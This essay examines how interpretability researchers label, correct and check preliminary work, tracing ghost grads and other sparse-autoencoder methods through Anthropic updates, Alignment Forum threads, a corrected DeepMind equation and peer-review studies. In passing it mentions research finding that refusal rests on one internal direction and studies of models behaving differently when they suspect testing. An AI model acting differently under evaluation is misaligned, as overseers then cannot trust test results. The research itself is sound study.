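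## How are preliminary results labelled, and what becomes of them?

Nanda and the other outside readers mostly examined papers that Anthropic considered finished. Researchers also publish work they consider unfinished, usually with a label indicating how much readers should rely on the results.

Distill's editors asked readers of the Circuits thread to treat it as "early stage exploratory research". Anthropic's team warned more bluntly that the thinking in its *Transformer Circuit Videos*, a set of informal talks from 2021, was very rough and that "errors are very possible". The team has compared its Circuits Updates to an informal lab-meeting report since at least May 2023. On forums, authors often put the label in the title, as Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did in December 2022 when they posted their first sparse autoencoder experiments as an "interim research report".

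Only the video label explicitly mentions errors. Words like "early stage" and "interim" could mean either that a result may be wrong or just that it is incomplete. The lab-meeting comparison suggests about the right level of trust, but at a real meeting the audience can ask how many times the speaker ran the experiment.

Readers can't tell from any of these labels what anyone checked. Distill used one label for the whole thread, so the article on high-low frequency detectors, which reported a long series of tests, had the same label as an opening essay that proposed three broad and speculative claims.

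The labels give a little more information about later plans. "Interim" implies that a fuller version will follow. The page for the videos directs viewers to the paper that replaced the first few. The Circuits Updates include both previews of fuller work and notes that will never become papers, and the team doesn't mark which are which.

Labels on individual notes can be much better, because researchers can explain how sure they are and why. In the January 2024 edition, Jermyn and colleagues listed features from an eight-layer language model, including ones for causes of death and email spam. They wrote that they were moderately confident in the descriptions, but less so than for the features they had studied closely in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They compared the list to a biologist's field notes, and said they had looked mainly for features relevant to safety, so it wasn't a random sample.

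### What the Circuits Updates contain

Anthropic published at least 19 editions between May 2023 and October 2026: two in 2023, eight in 2024, six in 2025 and three in 2026. That is about one every two months. In the August and September 2025 editions, the team called them "these monthly updates". One did come out every month from July to November that year, but at other times they were further apart.

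The early editions mixed different kinds of material. The May 2023 edition included research notes, a long review of other groups' work, and a digest of comments recently added to Anthropic's older papers. The digest was sensible, since few readers go back to a paper to see whether anyone has objected to it. Other editions included lists of open problems, job advertisements, and an essay by Tom Henighan on how the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid still led to useful discoveries.

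Later editions are often much shorter. The August 2025 edition contains only one case study, on how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it doesn't know the square root of 27 when told to be a preschool student. By July 2024 the team had begun naming an editor for each note.

The notes vary a lot in how much evidence they offer. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied pairs of features that look alike but have different effects. For example, two features seemed to represent "green", but only one affected the model's answer about the colour of grass. The other was mostly about web colour codes. The researchers asked another model to pick out the influential feature in each of ten small groups. Giving it information about what each feature connects to improved its average score from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give. They described the gain as modest and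 the problem as far from solved.

Some notes are replications. In September 2024, Ameisen and Batson confirmed a finding by Gould and colleagues that language models have "successor heads", attention heads that turn 2 into 3 or Wednesday into Thursday. In July 2024, Turner, Pearce and colleagues tried to reproduce a key result of Anthropic's own 2021 paper and found it unexpectedly sensitive to small details of training. They published the details and warned that if fewer than 10% of the patterns in a table made sense, a researcher might be "interpreting" mirages.

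The team has also used the updates to revise earlier claims, including some from full papers. One paper about toy networks had described a middle range of dataset sizes, between about 1,000 and 10,000 examples, where the networks seemed neither to memorise the data nor to learn general features. In July 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that this was partly an artefact of poor training. When they tried a range of learning rates, memorising remained the best solution up to about 500,000 examples.

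In the same edition, the team weakened a claim it had made two months earlier, in May. It had trained small models on rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current word is B, predict C". The rules conflicted in a way that a single attention head can't handle, because a head that attends to A passes on the same information whatever the current word is. The models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the team called "attention head superposition".

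By July, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah had worked out how a simpler model with two heads did this. One head always attends to the current word and promotes the right C, as if A had appeared. If A is present, the other head attends to A and does nothing. If A is absent, it attends to the current word and cancels the first head's output. Two heads can therefore implement many such conditional rules, and the team was no longer certain that superposition was the best description. The team didn't add a notice to the May note.

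### Ghost grads

The team revised its view of ghost grads in each of the three months after proposing the method. Ghost grads are meant to revive dead features, which are features of a sparse autoencoder that are never active. Training can't normally revive them because their input is always negative and the autoencoder replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is still zero after a small change to the weights, so training gets no signal about which way to move the weights. The earlier remedy, resampling, periodically gave dead features new starting weights.

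Jermyn and Templeton proposed the alternative in January 2024. They first calculate what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the residual

*r* = *x* − *x̂*

where *x* is the model's activity and *x̂* is the autoencoder's version of it. They then run the autoencoder again with only the dead features, meaning any that haven't been active for 2 million words or word fragments. In this second run they replace the usual function with an exponential, which is always positive and always has a slope. This gives an additional error term,

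‖*γD* exp(*Ex* + *b*) − *r*‖²

where *E* and *b* determine how active each dead feature would be, *D* holds the directions the features add, and *γ* scales the result to half the length of *r*. The result is deliberately too short, so training tends to make the dead features more active as well as pointing them towards whatever the autoencoder is missing. Finally, Jermyn and Templeton rescale this term to match the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the total.

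They reported very few dead features, often none, and results at least as good as those from resampling for the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the computation needed, which they thought was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could be dead even with resampling. Although the whole page was labelled as something to treat with caution, they wrote quite confidently that the new method "works significantly better".

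In February, Conerly reported a bug that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so the extra term had applied to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse, so at least some of the benefit had probably come from something other than reviving dead features. Conerly also clarified how confident the team was in the method. Ghost grads had helped a lot in one-layer models, but the first experiments on larger models had found little difference, and the team didn't have a good understanding of when or why they helped.

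In March, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues wrote that several methods from earlier updates, including ghost grads, no longer gave a meaningful improvement. The Anthropic team had fixed bugs and made other changes to its training, and planned to publish these after testing them further. Until then, outsiders didn't have the changes that had made ghost grads unnecessary, so the method might still have been useful to them.

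The new recipe came in April. With it, less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, and the team used neither resampling nor ghost grads. The researchers thought their most important change was to the penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the 2023 version every direction *d* had a length of 1, and the penalty was proportional to the sum of the activities *f*. In the new version the directions can have any length, and the penalty is

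*λ* × (*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The penalty formula has to include the length of *d* once that length can change. Otherwise, the autoencoder could make *f* ten times smaller and *d* ten times longer, which would cut the penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction. The team hadn't tested every change separately, so it isn't clear which ones prevented dead features.

All this took about three months, roughly as long as a paper now spends in review at ICLR. The team was open about the bug and its loss of confidence, and few researchers would report either so quickly after publishing a paper. But another month of work before the January note would probably have turned up both the bug and the weak results on larger models.

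Anthropic marked the older pages well. It added a sentence directly under the ghost grads headings in the January and February editions, saying that the team's views have changed and pointing to the March edition, so readers will see it before the instructions. The notice is undated, though, and omits both that the team stopped using the method and that the replacement is in the April edition.

### The tanh penalty

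The February 2024 edition also contains a method that went the other way. The usual penalty has a side effect, shrinkage, in which active features come out weaker than they should, because the autoencoder can always lower the penalty a little by turning them down. Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Bricken tried a penalty on each activity *f* of

(*A*/*B*) × tanh(*Bf*)

where tanh is a function that rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. When *f* is close to zero, this is almost the same as *A* × *f*, so features that are barely active feel the usual push towards zero. The push fades as *f* grows, and by the time *Bf* reaches 3 it is only about 1% of its original strength. Strong features keep nearly their full size.

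For a given number of active features, the new autoencoders preserved more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin, when their reconstruction replaced its real activity. But their features were much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, some on more than 10% of the text, and such frequent features rarely have a clear meaning. Jermyn and colleagues varied both constants and made small changes to the design, but neither fixed the problem. They set the method aside and wrote that it "no longer seems promising".

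The problem had gone six months later, in August 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues compared six kinds of autoencoder. In their tests, the language model Claude 3 Haiku predicted what features respond to. For one test, Claude wrote two sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved some concept, such as the taste of coffee. If a feature was active on just one of the sentences, Haiku was shown other texts that activate the feature and picked the sentence it expected to do the same. All the newer designs beat the standard one. The tanh design now had about as many very frequent features as the other new designs, and they were about as easy to interpret.

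The researchers' best guess was that the April changes had helped, but they hadn't run the experiments that would show which one did. Their tests were also weakened by the choice of the three scores that best tracked the ordinary training loss, which assumed that a lower loss means better features. The tanh autoencoders of February had been a warning that good scores can go with bad features. The direct count of very frequent features is better evidence here because it measures the earlier problem.

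In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues included the tanh penalty in the recipe they offered to outside groups. They now applied it to *f*‖*d*‖, the size of what a feature adds to the reconstruction, instead of to *f* alone. They had also adopted JumpReLU, a technique from Google DeepMind that sets a feature to zero unless its activity passes a learned threshold. They added a small penalty on features that don't fire, which they found extremely helpful against dead features. Like ghost grads, it gives inactive features a training signal, but much more simply. They also chose each feature's starting settings so that it would fire reasonably often at first, and increased the main penalty throughout training instead of only during the first 5%.

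These later additions probably weren't what made the tanh penalty work, because it was already working in August. The February researchers were right about the autoencoders they had, but they mistook a problem with the whole training process for a problem with tanh. Someone who reads only the February note will still find the method described as unpromising, because Anthropic added notices to that edition about ghost grads and two other methods, but not about tanh.

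### A wrong starting range

The January 2025 recipe also had an error, in the range of the small random numbers that fill the autoencoder's direction matrix before training. The note originally gave the range as −1/*n* to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of values in the model's activity. The correct range is −1/√*n* to 1/√*n*.

For a model with *n* = 4096, the numbers should go up to 1/√*n*, or 1/64, but in the original version they went up to only 1/4096, which is 64 times too small. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the same matrix, so it would be 64 times too small as well.

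A careful reader could have caught this by working out the length of each starting direction. A random number between −*a* and *a* has an average square of *a*²/3, so a direction made of *n* such numbers has a length of about

*a* × √(*n*/3)

The length is about 0.58 for a model of any size when *a* = 1/√*n*, but about 0.009 when *a* = 1/*n* and *n* = 4096. The second formula, which was wrong, gives a length well below the range of 0.05 to 1 that the team had recommended in April 2024.

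Mistakes like this are hard to notice because the code still runs. Training might recover from the bad start, or it might produce a worse autoencoder, and somebody might blame the method. Two smaller mistakes are still on the page. The recipe gives the main penalty's strength as about 10 in one place and 20 in another, and the stated dimensions of the direction matrix don't fit the equation that uses it. The wrong dimensions are less dangerous because a program that used them would normally stop with an error.

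Anthropic's correction is at the top of the note and gives both the wrong formula and the right one, so anyone who copied the formula early can check their code. It is more useful than the notice about ghost grads but is also undated, so readers can't tell how long the wrong version was online. The team did better in the October 2025 edition, where Bhargava and colleagues described another way to choose starting weights. In a notice dated 3 November, the team thanks Lee Sharkey for pointing out earlier work on the idea and explains what the new note adds to it.

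### What happens when others cite an update

People outside Anthropic started using ghost grads almost at once. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a forum post from early 2024, presented twelve autoencoders for a small, widely studied language model. Its author had heard about ghost grads only the week before. The post describes them as useful "advice" from Anthropic and says that they and two other changes cut the training time from 20 hours to 3. The author called the post "fairly informal" but didn't repeat Anthropic's warning about the method.

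Within a day, a reader found that the author's code didn't work as intended because it applied the usual function before the exponential. A dead feature's input is always negative, so the first step turned it into 0 and the second turned 0 into 1. This happened whatever the weights were, so the encoder weights of dead features still got no training signal. After further tests, the author explained that there were few dead features in the later layers mainly because the new autoencoders were smaller. Training was faster for a similar reason. The new autoencoders had half as many features and trained on 30% as much text, which would cut 20 hours to exactly 3 (20 × 0.5 × 0.3). A corrected version did reduce the number of dead features.

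*A note on ghost grads*, a short explanation posted online, warns about a different mistake, which its author had seen in a couple of independent implementations. These programs added a constant to the dead features' output before comparing it with the residual, although the ordinary reconstruction already includes that constant. The January note had described the method as a list of steps in words, which may be why people got it wrong. *A note on ghost grads* gives equations for using the method correctly, but doesn't discuss whether anyone should still use it.

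The clearest account of the method's changed status is in a survey, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). It describes ghost gradients as an alternative to resampling, citing Jermyn and Templeton, but adds that "recent results have found this approach suboptimal", citing the April update. It also notes a disagreement over one of the training method's settings, which the team had revised in the same period.

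Later papers that use a preliminary method tend to leave out that it was dropped. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a modified version of ghost grads by default, citing the January note. Tests supported this choice. Without the modified ghost grads, the number of dead features rose significantly during training, and the autoencoders did worse on the paper's evaluation. But the paper's description of the method doesn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the original version the year before.

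By 2026, papers were treating ghost grads as an established technique. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists them with resampling among the "standard approaches" to dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites *Towards Monosemanticity* for them, although that 2023 paper used resampling. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits another full paper, which Anthropic published in May 2024, and describes a group of techniques that includes ghost grads as having "proven effective". The same passage reports that about 65% of the features in the May 2024 paper's largest autoencoder were dead.

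These examples can't show how common the problem is, and the practical harm is probably small, since anyone who tries ghost grads can count the dead features. Still, Anthropic's notices reach only people who open the right page. Both mistaken citations lead to finished papers, with no lab-meeting label and no notice about ghost grads. Even a correct reference to "Jermyn & Templeton, 2024" looks like a reference to a finished paper, so people who read only the reference won't see the label unless the person citing the note repeats it.

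## How is research checked on the Alignment Forum?

The researcher who wrote the faulty ghost grads code had posted the autoencoders on the Alignment Forum, so the reader who spotted the problem could point it out in a comment. The forum relies on volunteers like this reader, whom nobody had assigned to check the code. How well it catches mistakes depends on who reads a post and who can reply to it.

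### Members and everyone else

Members of the forum can post without review and, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* from 2021, can also promote posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. Because this gives each member some of an editor's power, the administrators are selective about whom they admit. They usually wait until several existing members are excited about someone's work, even if that person works on AI alignment professionally. Readers have complained that the FAQ's advice to newcomers is out of date and leaves out interpretability.

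While a non-member's submission waits for approval, the administrators can watch the reaction to it on LessWrong. If several members are already discussing it, they will probably accept it. Rejected authors receive at least one sentence of explanation.

This selects work that members want to read, which is a reasonable way to run a specialist forum. But people who join because existing members like their work are likely to share those members' assumptions. A non-member who doubts the assumptions can comment on LessWrong, but the comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator approves it.

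The rules have sometimes kept out specialists too. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student in interpretability describes being unable to answer comments on a forum post that listed them as an author. The student had applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. The forum made submissions easier in August 2021, and authors whose LessWrong posts are promoted to the forum can now reply to comments on their own work.

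Members and other readers also vote on posts and comments. The two sites keep separate scores, called karma, and the FAQ calls this rating system "peer review", in quotation marks. The quotation marks are appropriate, since a vote takes one click and the voter doesn't have to check anything.

Useful checks can get very few votes. A comment by Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had a score of one point. He had read the code behind a post on transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, and found that he had misunderstood the post's description of what a transcoder takes as input. He suggested a clearer wording. Anyone rebuilding the method from the text could have made the same mistake.

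### A wrong equation in a DeepMind paper

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for shrinkage, the tendency of sparse autoencoders to underestimate how active features are. Their method separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is, and applies the usual penalty only to detection. They posted the paper on the forum on 25 April 2024.

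The paper has a simple illustration of shrinkage. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature, *f*, and has to reproduce the number 1. If the penalty has a strength of 1, training minimises

(1 − *f*)² + *f*

This is lowest at *f* = ½, so the autoencoder returns ½ even though it could return 1 exactly.

To measure shrinkage in real autoencoders, the team defined a number *γ* (gamma). If *x* is the model's activity and *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction, dividing *x̂* by *γ* is meant to bring it as close as possible to *x*. A value of 1 means rescaling can't improve the reconstruction, and a lower value means the reconstruction is too small. In the example, *γ* should be ½, because ½ divided by ½ is 1.

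Sam Marks, whose own work on sparse autoencoders the paper cites, tried these numbers in the paper's equation 10 and got 1/√3, or about 0.58. He reported this in a comment and suggested another formula. Conmy replied "Oh oops, thanks so much", promised to update the paper, and adjusted Marks's formula to

*γ* = average of (*x̂* · *x*) / average of ‖*x*‖²

Here *x̂* · *x* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*x*‖² is the squared length of *x*. With Marks's numbers, this gives ½ ÷ 1 = ½.

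But Marks noticed that this formula didn't fit the paper's explanation of *γ*. The formula finds the multiple of *x* that is closest to *x̂*, whereas the explanation was about rescaling *x̂* to match *x*. The two agree only if *x* and *x̂* point in the same direction. Suppose they have equal length but are 45° apart. Either one is then closest to the other when shortened to about 0.71 of its length. Conmy's formula therefore gives *γ* = 0.71, which looks like shrinkage. Under the paper's explanation, *x̂* should be multiplied by 0.71, which is the same as dividing it by about 1.41, so *γ* = 1.41 and the reconstruction is too long.

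Conmy's formula seemed to imply that even an autoencoder with no bias towards small values would shrink its input whenever its reconstructions pointed in slightly the wrong direction. Marks couldn't see why, then, the paper's graph showed no shrinkage for the new design. Rohin Shah, another of the paper's authors, answered that the team had chosen its measure to avoid counting this effect, and said they would go through everything more carefully the next day.

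Senthooran Rajamanoharan then found two mistakes in his own working. He had started from the right definition, with *x̂* divided by *γ*, but rearranged it incorrectly to get equation 9. In deriving equation 10, he had used the autoencoder's ordinary error instead of the smaller error that remains after rescaling.

The second mistake accounts for the 1/√3. When the rescaled reconstruction is as close to *x* as possible, the remaining error is at right angles to it, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

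*γ*² = ‖*x̂*‖² / (‖*x*‖² − error after rescaling)

In Marks's example, rescaling leaves no error, so *γ*² = ¼ ÷ (1 − 0) = ¼, and *γ* = ½. The ordinary error is (1 − ½)² = ¼. Using this error in the formula instead gives *γ*² = ¼ ÷ (1 − ¼) = ⅓, and *γ* = 1/√3.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced equation 10 with

*γ* = average of ‖*x̂*‖² / average of (*x̂* · *x*)

which gives ¼ ÷ ½ = ½ in the example. They also corrected equation 9, added a footnote about the derivation, redrew the graph and thanked Marks in the paper.

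The conclusion stayed the same. The new design still had a *γ* of about 1, while ordinary autoencoders were below 1 and got worse as the penalty increased. Rajamanoharan explained that the faulty formula is almost right when *γ* is close to 1, which was probably why the team hadn't noticed the problem. If an autoencoder turns 1 into 0.9, the faulty formula gives about 0.905. The formula never gives less than the true value, because the ordinary error is at least as large as the error after rescaling. So the mistake had made ordinary autoencoders look slightly better than they were, which slightly understated the new design's advantage.

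This is about as well as public correction can go. The critic was a specialist, and the authors were attentive and explained what had gone wrong as well as fixing it. The error was also unusually easy to catch, since Marks could find it by hand from two numbers. To find a fault in the training code, someone would have had to read the code or train an autoencoder. Neel Nanda, another author, mentioned in the thread that his colleagues had turned a blog post into the paper in two weeks, including rerunning all the experiments. With an extra week, they might have caught the mistake themselves.

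The votes were a poor guide to which comments mattered. Marks's comment praising the paper's writing had 12 points, while his report of the wrong equation had 6.

### What else came up in the thread

The thread has 32 comments by eight people, four of whom co-wrote the paper. A commenter from OpenAI, posting as leogao, asked how large the autoencoders were. The authors had forgotten to include the sizes and promised to add them.

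leogao also questioned one of the paper's main scores, "loss recovered". Researchers replace part of a model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They then compare this with the damage from setting the same activity to zero:

*loss recovered* = 1 − (damage from the reconstruction / damage from zeros)

Setting the activity to zero can ruin a model's predictions, so almost any other replacement looks good by comparison. In another of the DeepMind team's experiments, on the language model GPT-2 XL, an autoencoder raised the prediction error from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above 10. By this measure, the autoencoder recovered about 97.5% of the model's performance. leogao suggested that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of the performance of GPT-4, a much more capable model, by the same measure.

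Nanda agreed that the comparison with zeros was "pretty sketchy", but thought it didn't affect the paper's result, because the same scale applied to both kinds of autoencoder. That seems right for the ranking of the two kinds, but a reader who saw only the percentages could still overestimate both. Conmy said the revised paper would include the underlying prediction errors, so readers could choose another scale.

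Marks also wrongly doubted the paper's warning that a common technique for estimating a feature's effect would work poorly on the new design. Nanda explained that the technique uses only slopes, so it can't detect the sudden jump when a feature switches on, and Marks agreed. An exchange like this might take weeks through a journal.

### From forum post to conference paper

Two days after the DeepMind paper, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its internal activity. They called the post a preview of an upcoming paper. It was very popular, with 257 points, and soon drew an objection.

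A commenter posting as Dan H argued that the post should have cited an earlier paper, part of which had already shown the same thing. On 29 April, two days after the post went up, Arditi (2024) wrote that the group had responded by removing a section on how to cite the post and adding one on related work, which cited the earlier paper and many others.

Conmy thought the post had originally handled credit poorly and that its critics had improved it. But he rejected the suggestion of plagiarism, because changing an experiment and extending it to larger models is original work. His verdict seems fair, although he knew all the post's authors, as he disclosed.

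The argument was harder to follow because people can edit their comments. According to Arditi, Dan H added the sentence "This should be cited" after Arditi had replied. Later readers would have thought Arditi was ignoring a simple request for a citation, when he had been answering an accusation of duplicate work, so he had to add a note explaining the order of events. Conmy handled his own mistake better in another thread, where he had challenged a claim and then found evidence for it. He crossed out the challenge but left it readable, and added the evidence.

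*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) appeared on arXiv on 17 June, seven weeks after the forum post. The next day, the group linked to it from the top of the original post, so readers of the preview can find the fuller version. The paper was in its third version by 30 October, and NeurIPS accepted it for its 2024 meeting.

The NeurIPS version by Arditi and colleagues covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and has two more authors than the post. Both, Daniel Paleka and Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky), had been thanked in the post for conversations and review. It is normal for helpful reviewers to become authors, but the people who checked the post were therefore not independent of the finished paper. The public dispute on the forum was about credit, so it improved the paper's treatment of earlier research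 but did much less to test the experiments.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also published their autoencoder paper at NeurIPS that year, after correcting the equations and changing the title to *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The new title describes the experiments more precisely, but someone who knows only that title might not find the forum thread about the error.

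### Organised reviews

LessWrong holds an annual review of older posts, including those from the Alignment Forum. Users vote on which posts deserve attention, write reviews of them, and then vote again. *The 2021 Review Phase* asks especially for thorough reviews of the posts that did best in the first vote. The organisers also offered money for reviews, and had awarded $4,425 by the time of *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*.

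The review can lead people to reconsider their earlier views. One contributor to *Reviews (All Years)* returned to a post they had mildly criticised when it came out. They were somewhat surprised that their comment had become the top-voted one, because they hadn't engaged much with the idea. For years, readers may have taken it for the most considered response.

The annual review is a limited way to find errors. It comes at least a year after publication, when others may have already built on a mistake. It also favours posts that readers remember and liked, so an obscure post with a bug in its code is unlikely to get a review. The ranking used in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* gave triple weight to votes from users with at least 1,000 karma. That probably filters out some careless votes, but it also gives more say to people whose views are already popular on the site. The organisers ran the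 review for another purpose, which was to find out whether their work on LessWrong was leading to better ideas.

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts in depth and learn what peer review for AI alignment might look like. They appear to have started the project themselves, not at the forum's request.

One of the posts the reviewers chose was about what AI developers could build with a trillion times as much computing power. An organiser of the annual review later agreed with the post's author that the reviewers had misrepresented part of the argument. Conference reviewers make this kind of mistake too, but here everyone could see both the review and the objection. Public review can be uncomfortable for authors, though. One commenter wanted the reviewers to ask permission first, because fear of a prominent bad review might stop people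 from sharing unfinished work.

### Text written by AI

Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's rules on AI-written text affect research on both sites. The rules, announced by March 2026, require authors to put such text in a marked block that names the model. This includes text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, or the other way round. The rules exempt code and light editing by a model. Authors may also use a model to find facts and arguments, provided that they write the sentences themselves.

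The moderators used to enforce their rules very inconsistently against established users. They now automatically detect and reject unmarked AI text from both established users and newcomers. Their main concern is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident about a claim, the author shouldn't have to admit that the wording came from a model and that they aren't confident.

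Nanda objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his own popular posts on interpretability, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it in his style, and edits the result. He thought a label would make readers dismiss the posts as low-quality AI text, and said he stood by their content as if he had written every word. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that their detector had scored them zero. One moderator added that authors, including some with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stand behind AI-written text.

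The rules may help readers know what an author believes, but they do little to show whether a result is right. An author could have a model write and run all the code for an experiment, describe the experiment in their own words, and publish the post without a label. The moderators' concern about confidence applies to such a post too, because the author may not know the code well enough to answer questions about it.

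### DeepMind's informal updates

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first progress update in April 2024. The team borrowed Anthropic's comparison of such updates to a lab meeting, but warned readers more frankly, "We expect to be wrong about at least some of the things in here!" One post briefly summarized seven notes, and another contained them in full. The team tried to state how confident it was in each result.

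In one note, the team repeated Anthropic's work on ghost grads, a remedy for dead features, and found that the method did worse than resampling, the older remedy. Multiplying the extra error term by the proportion of dead features made ghost grads competitive, but the team still saw no strong reason to switch. Anthropic was also losing confidence in the method at about the same time. A failed replication of an informal note would be unusual as a conference paper, but it could save another group weeks of work.

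The team also tried several training changes that Anthropic had suggested in February. It adopted only one, a setting that removes momentum from training, and that change helped only sometimes.

In the full notes, Google DeepMind's researchers included results that complicated their findings. They had tried to steer GPT-2 XL by adding directions to its internal activity. A single autoencoder feature for anger worked better than the direction from earlier research, but for weddings, the obvious features did notably worse than the original direction. The researchers weren't sure why subtracting certain other features helped. They also reported that most of the autoencoder's features were dead.

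An autoencoder computes how active each feature is. In another note, researchers replaced this step with a slower search for the best values, which made the reconstructions more accurate. The results of the two methods agreed for strong activity but hardly at all for weak activity. A commenter suspected that the search gained its extra accuracy from meaningless weak activity, and suggested setting all values below some threshold to zero for both methods. If the advantage then disappeared, the suspicion would be right. A good reviewer might make a similarly specific suggestion, but on a forum nobody has to follow it up.

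Later updates have been narrower. The second, in March 2025, was about disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In June 2026 the team published five informal updates in about a week, each on one subject. These included studies of how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, how to find differences between two models automatically, and which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties. Separate posts make it easier to find and discuss a particular result than in 2024, when seven notes shared a comment section.

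Few readers had commented, though. The five posts listed under *GDM Interp Progress Updates* had between one and seven comments each by 21 June, five to ten days after they appeared. The full notes of 2024 had received ten comments in two years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, about the team's change of direction, had 39 comments after seven months, while its companion piece had 68 points and one comment. Readers can form an opinion about a research strategy much more easily than they can check an experiment, and a high score doesn't guarantee much discussion of either.

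A post with one comment may have had several careful readers who found nothing wrong, or no careful readers. Someone who repeats an experiment and gets the same result has little reason to announce it, so successful checks can go unrecorded. Outsiders can question the reasoning in the Gemini studies and try similar experiments on open models, but they can't rerun the original experiments without access to Google's model and training data.

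## What does peer review catch, and what else does it provide?

Conference reviewers, unlike forum readers, have to read a paper whether or not it interests them. How much authors lose by skipping peer review depends partly on how many mistakes reviewers would have found.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what peer review catches by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

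Some of the reviewers then received training, face to face or through a self-taught package, but it made little difference. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. In a trial with 221 reviewers, hiding the authors' names didn't help either. Reviewers commented on about two of the paper's weaknesses whether or not they knew who had written it.

Several reviewers together should do better than one. If each has a 29% chance of noticing a given error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three notices it is

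1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64

The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In the BMJ experiment, reviewers most often noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments.

Counting the errors reviewers report can make them look worse than they are, because an editor doesn't need a full list to reject a paper with fatal flaws. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, has described putting eight errors into a paper and sending it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of those reviewers wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted.

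But early stopping doesn't explain most of what Schroter and colleagues found, because reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than those who didn't. Over 60% of those who rejected it had noticed the biased assignment of patients, one of its worst faults, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Researchers now run similar tests on AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. This weakness matters for interpretability, where papers often lack a needed comparison, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights.

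GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check how many of the rest were right. An author might have to go through 50 comments per paper to find the seven useful ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) can measure false alarms because it has the AI review a clean copy of each paper as well as altered ones.

Litvak's papers and errors differ from the BMJ's, so the two sets of scores don't show that AI beats people. King and Worthington (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two other comparisons, which had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, people raised more detailed and varied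 points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about 30 cents per paper, so someone who publishes on a forum can get this kind of check as easily as a conference can. Forum authors are free to ignore the result, but a conference can reject a paper whose authors ignore a serious problem.

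### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, the conference's chairs had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed about 43 of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

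NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed about 203, or 23%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers. If they had drawn that share at random, the expected rate of disagreement would have been

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.35

The committees therefore did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. The conference had grown more than fivefold since the earlier experiment, and the disagreement had stayed about the same.

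This doesn't mean that reviewers missed errors in half the papers. The programme chairs of ICLR distinguish a paper's correctness, meaning whether it gives convincing evidence for its main claims, from its significance, which they call entirely subjective. Reviewers judge both, and much of the disagreement seems to be about significance. Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score for a paper into

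*score* = *f* + *b* + *e*

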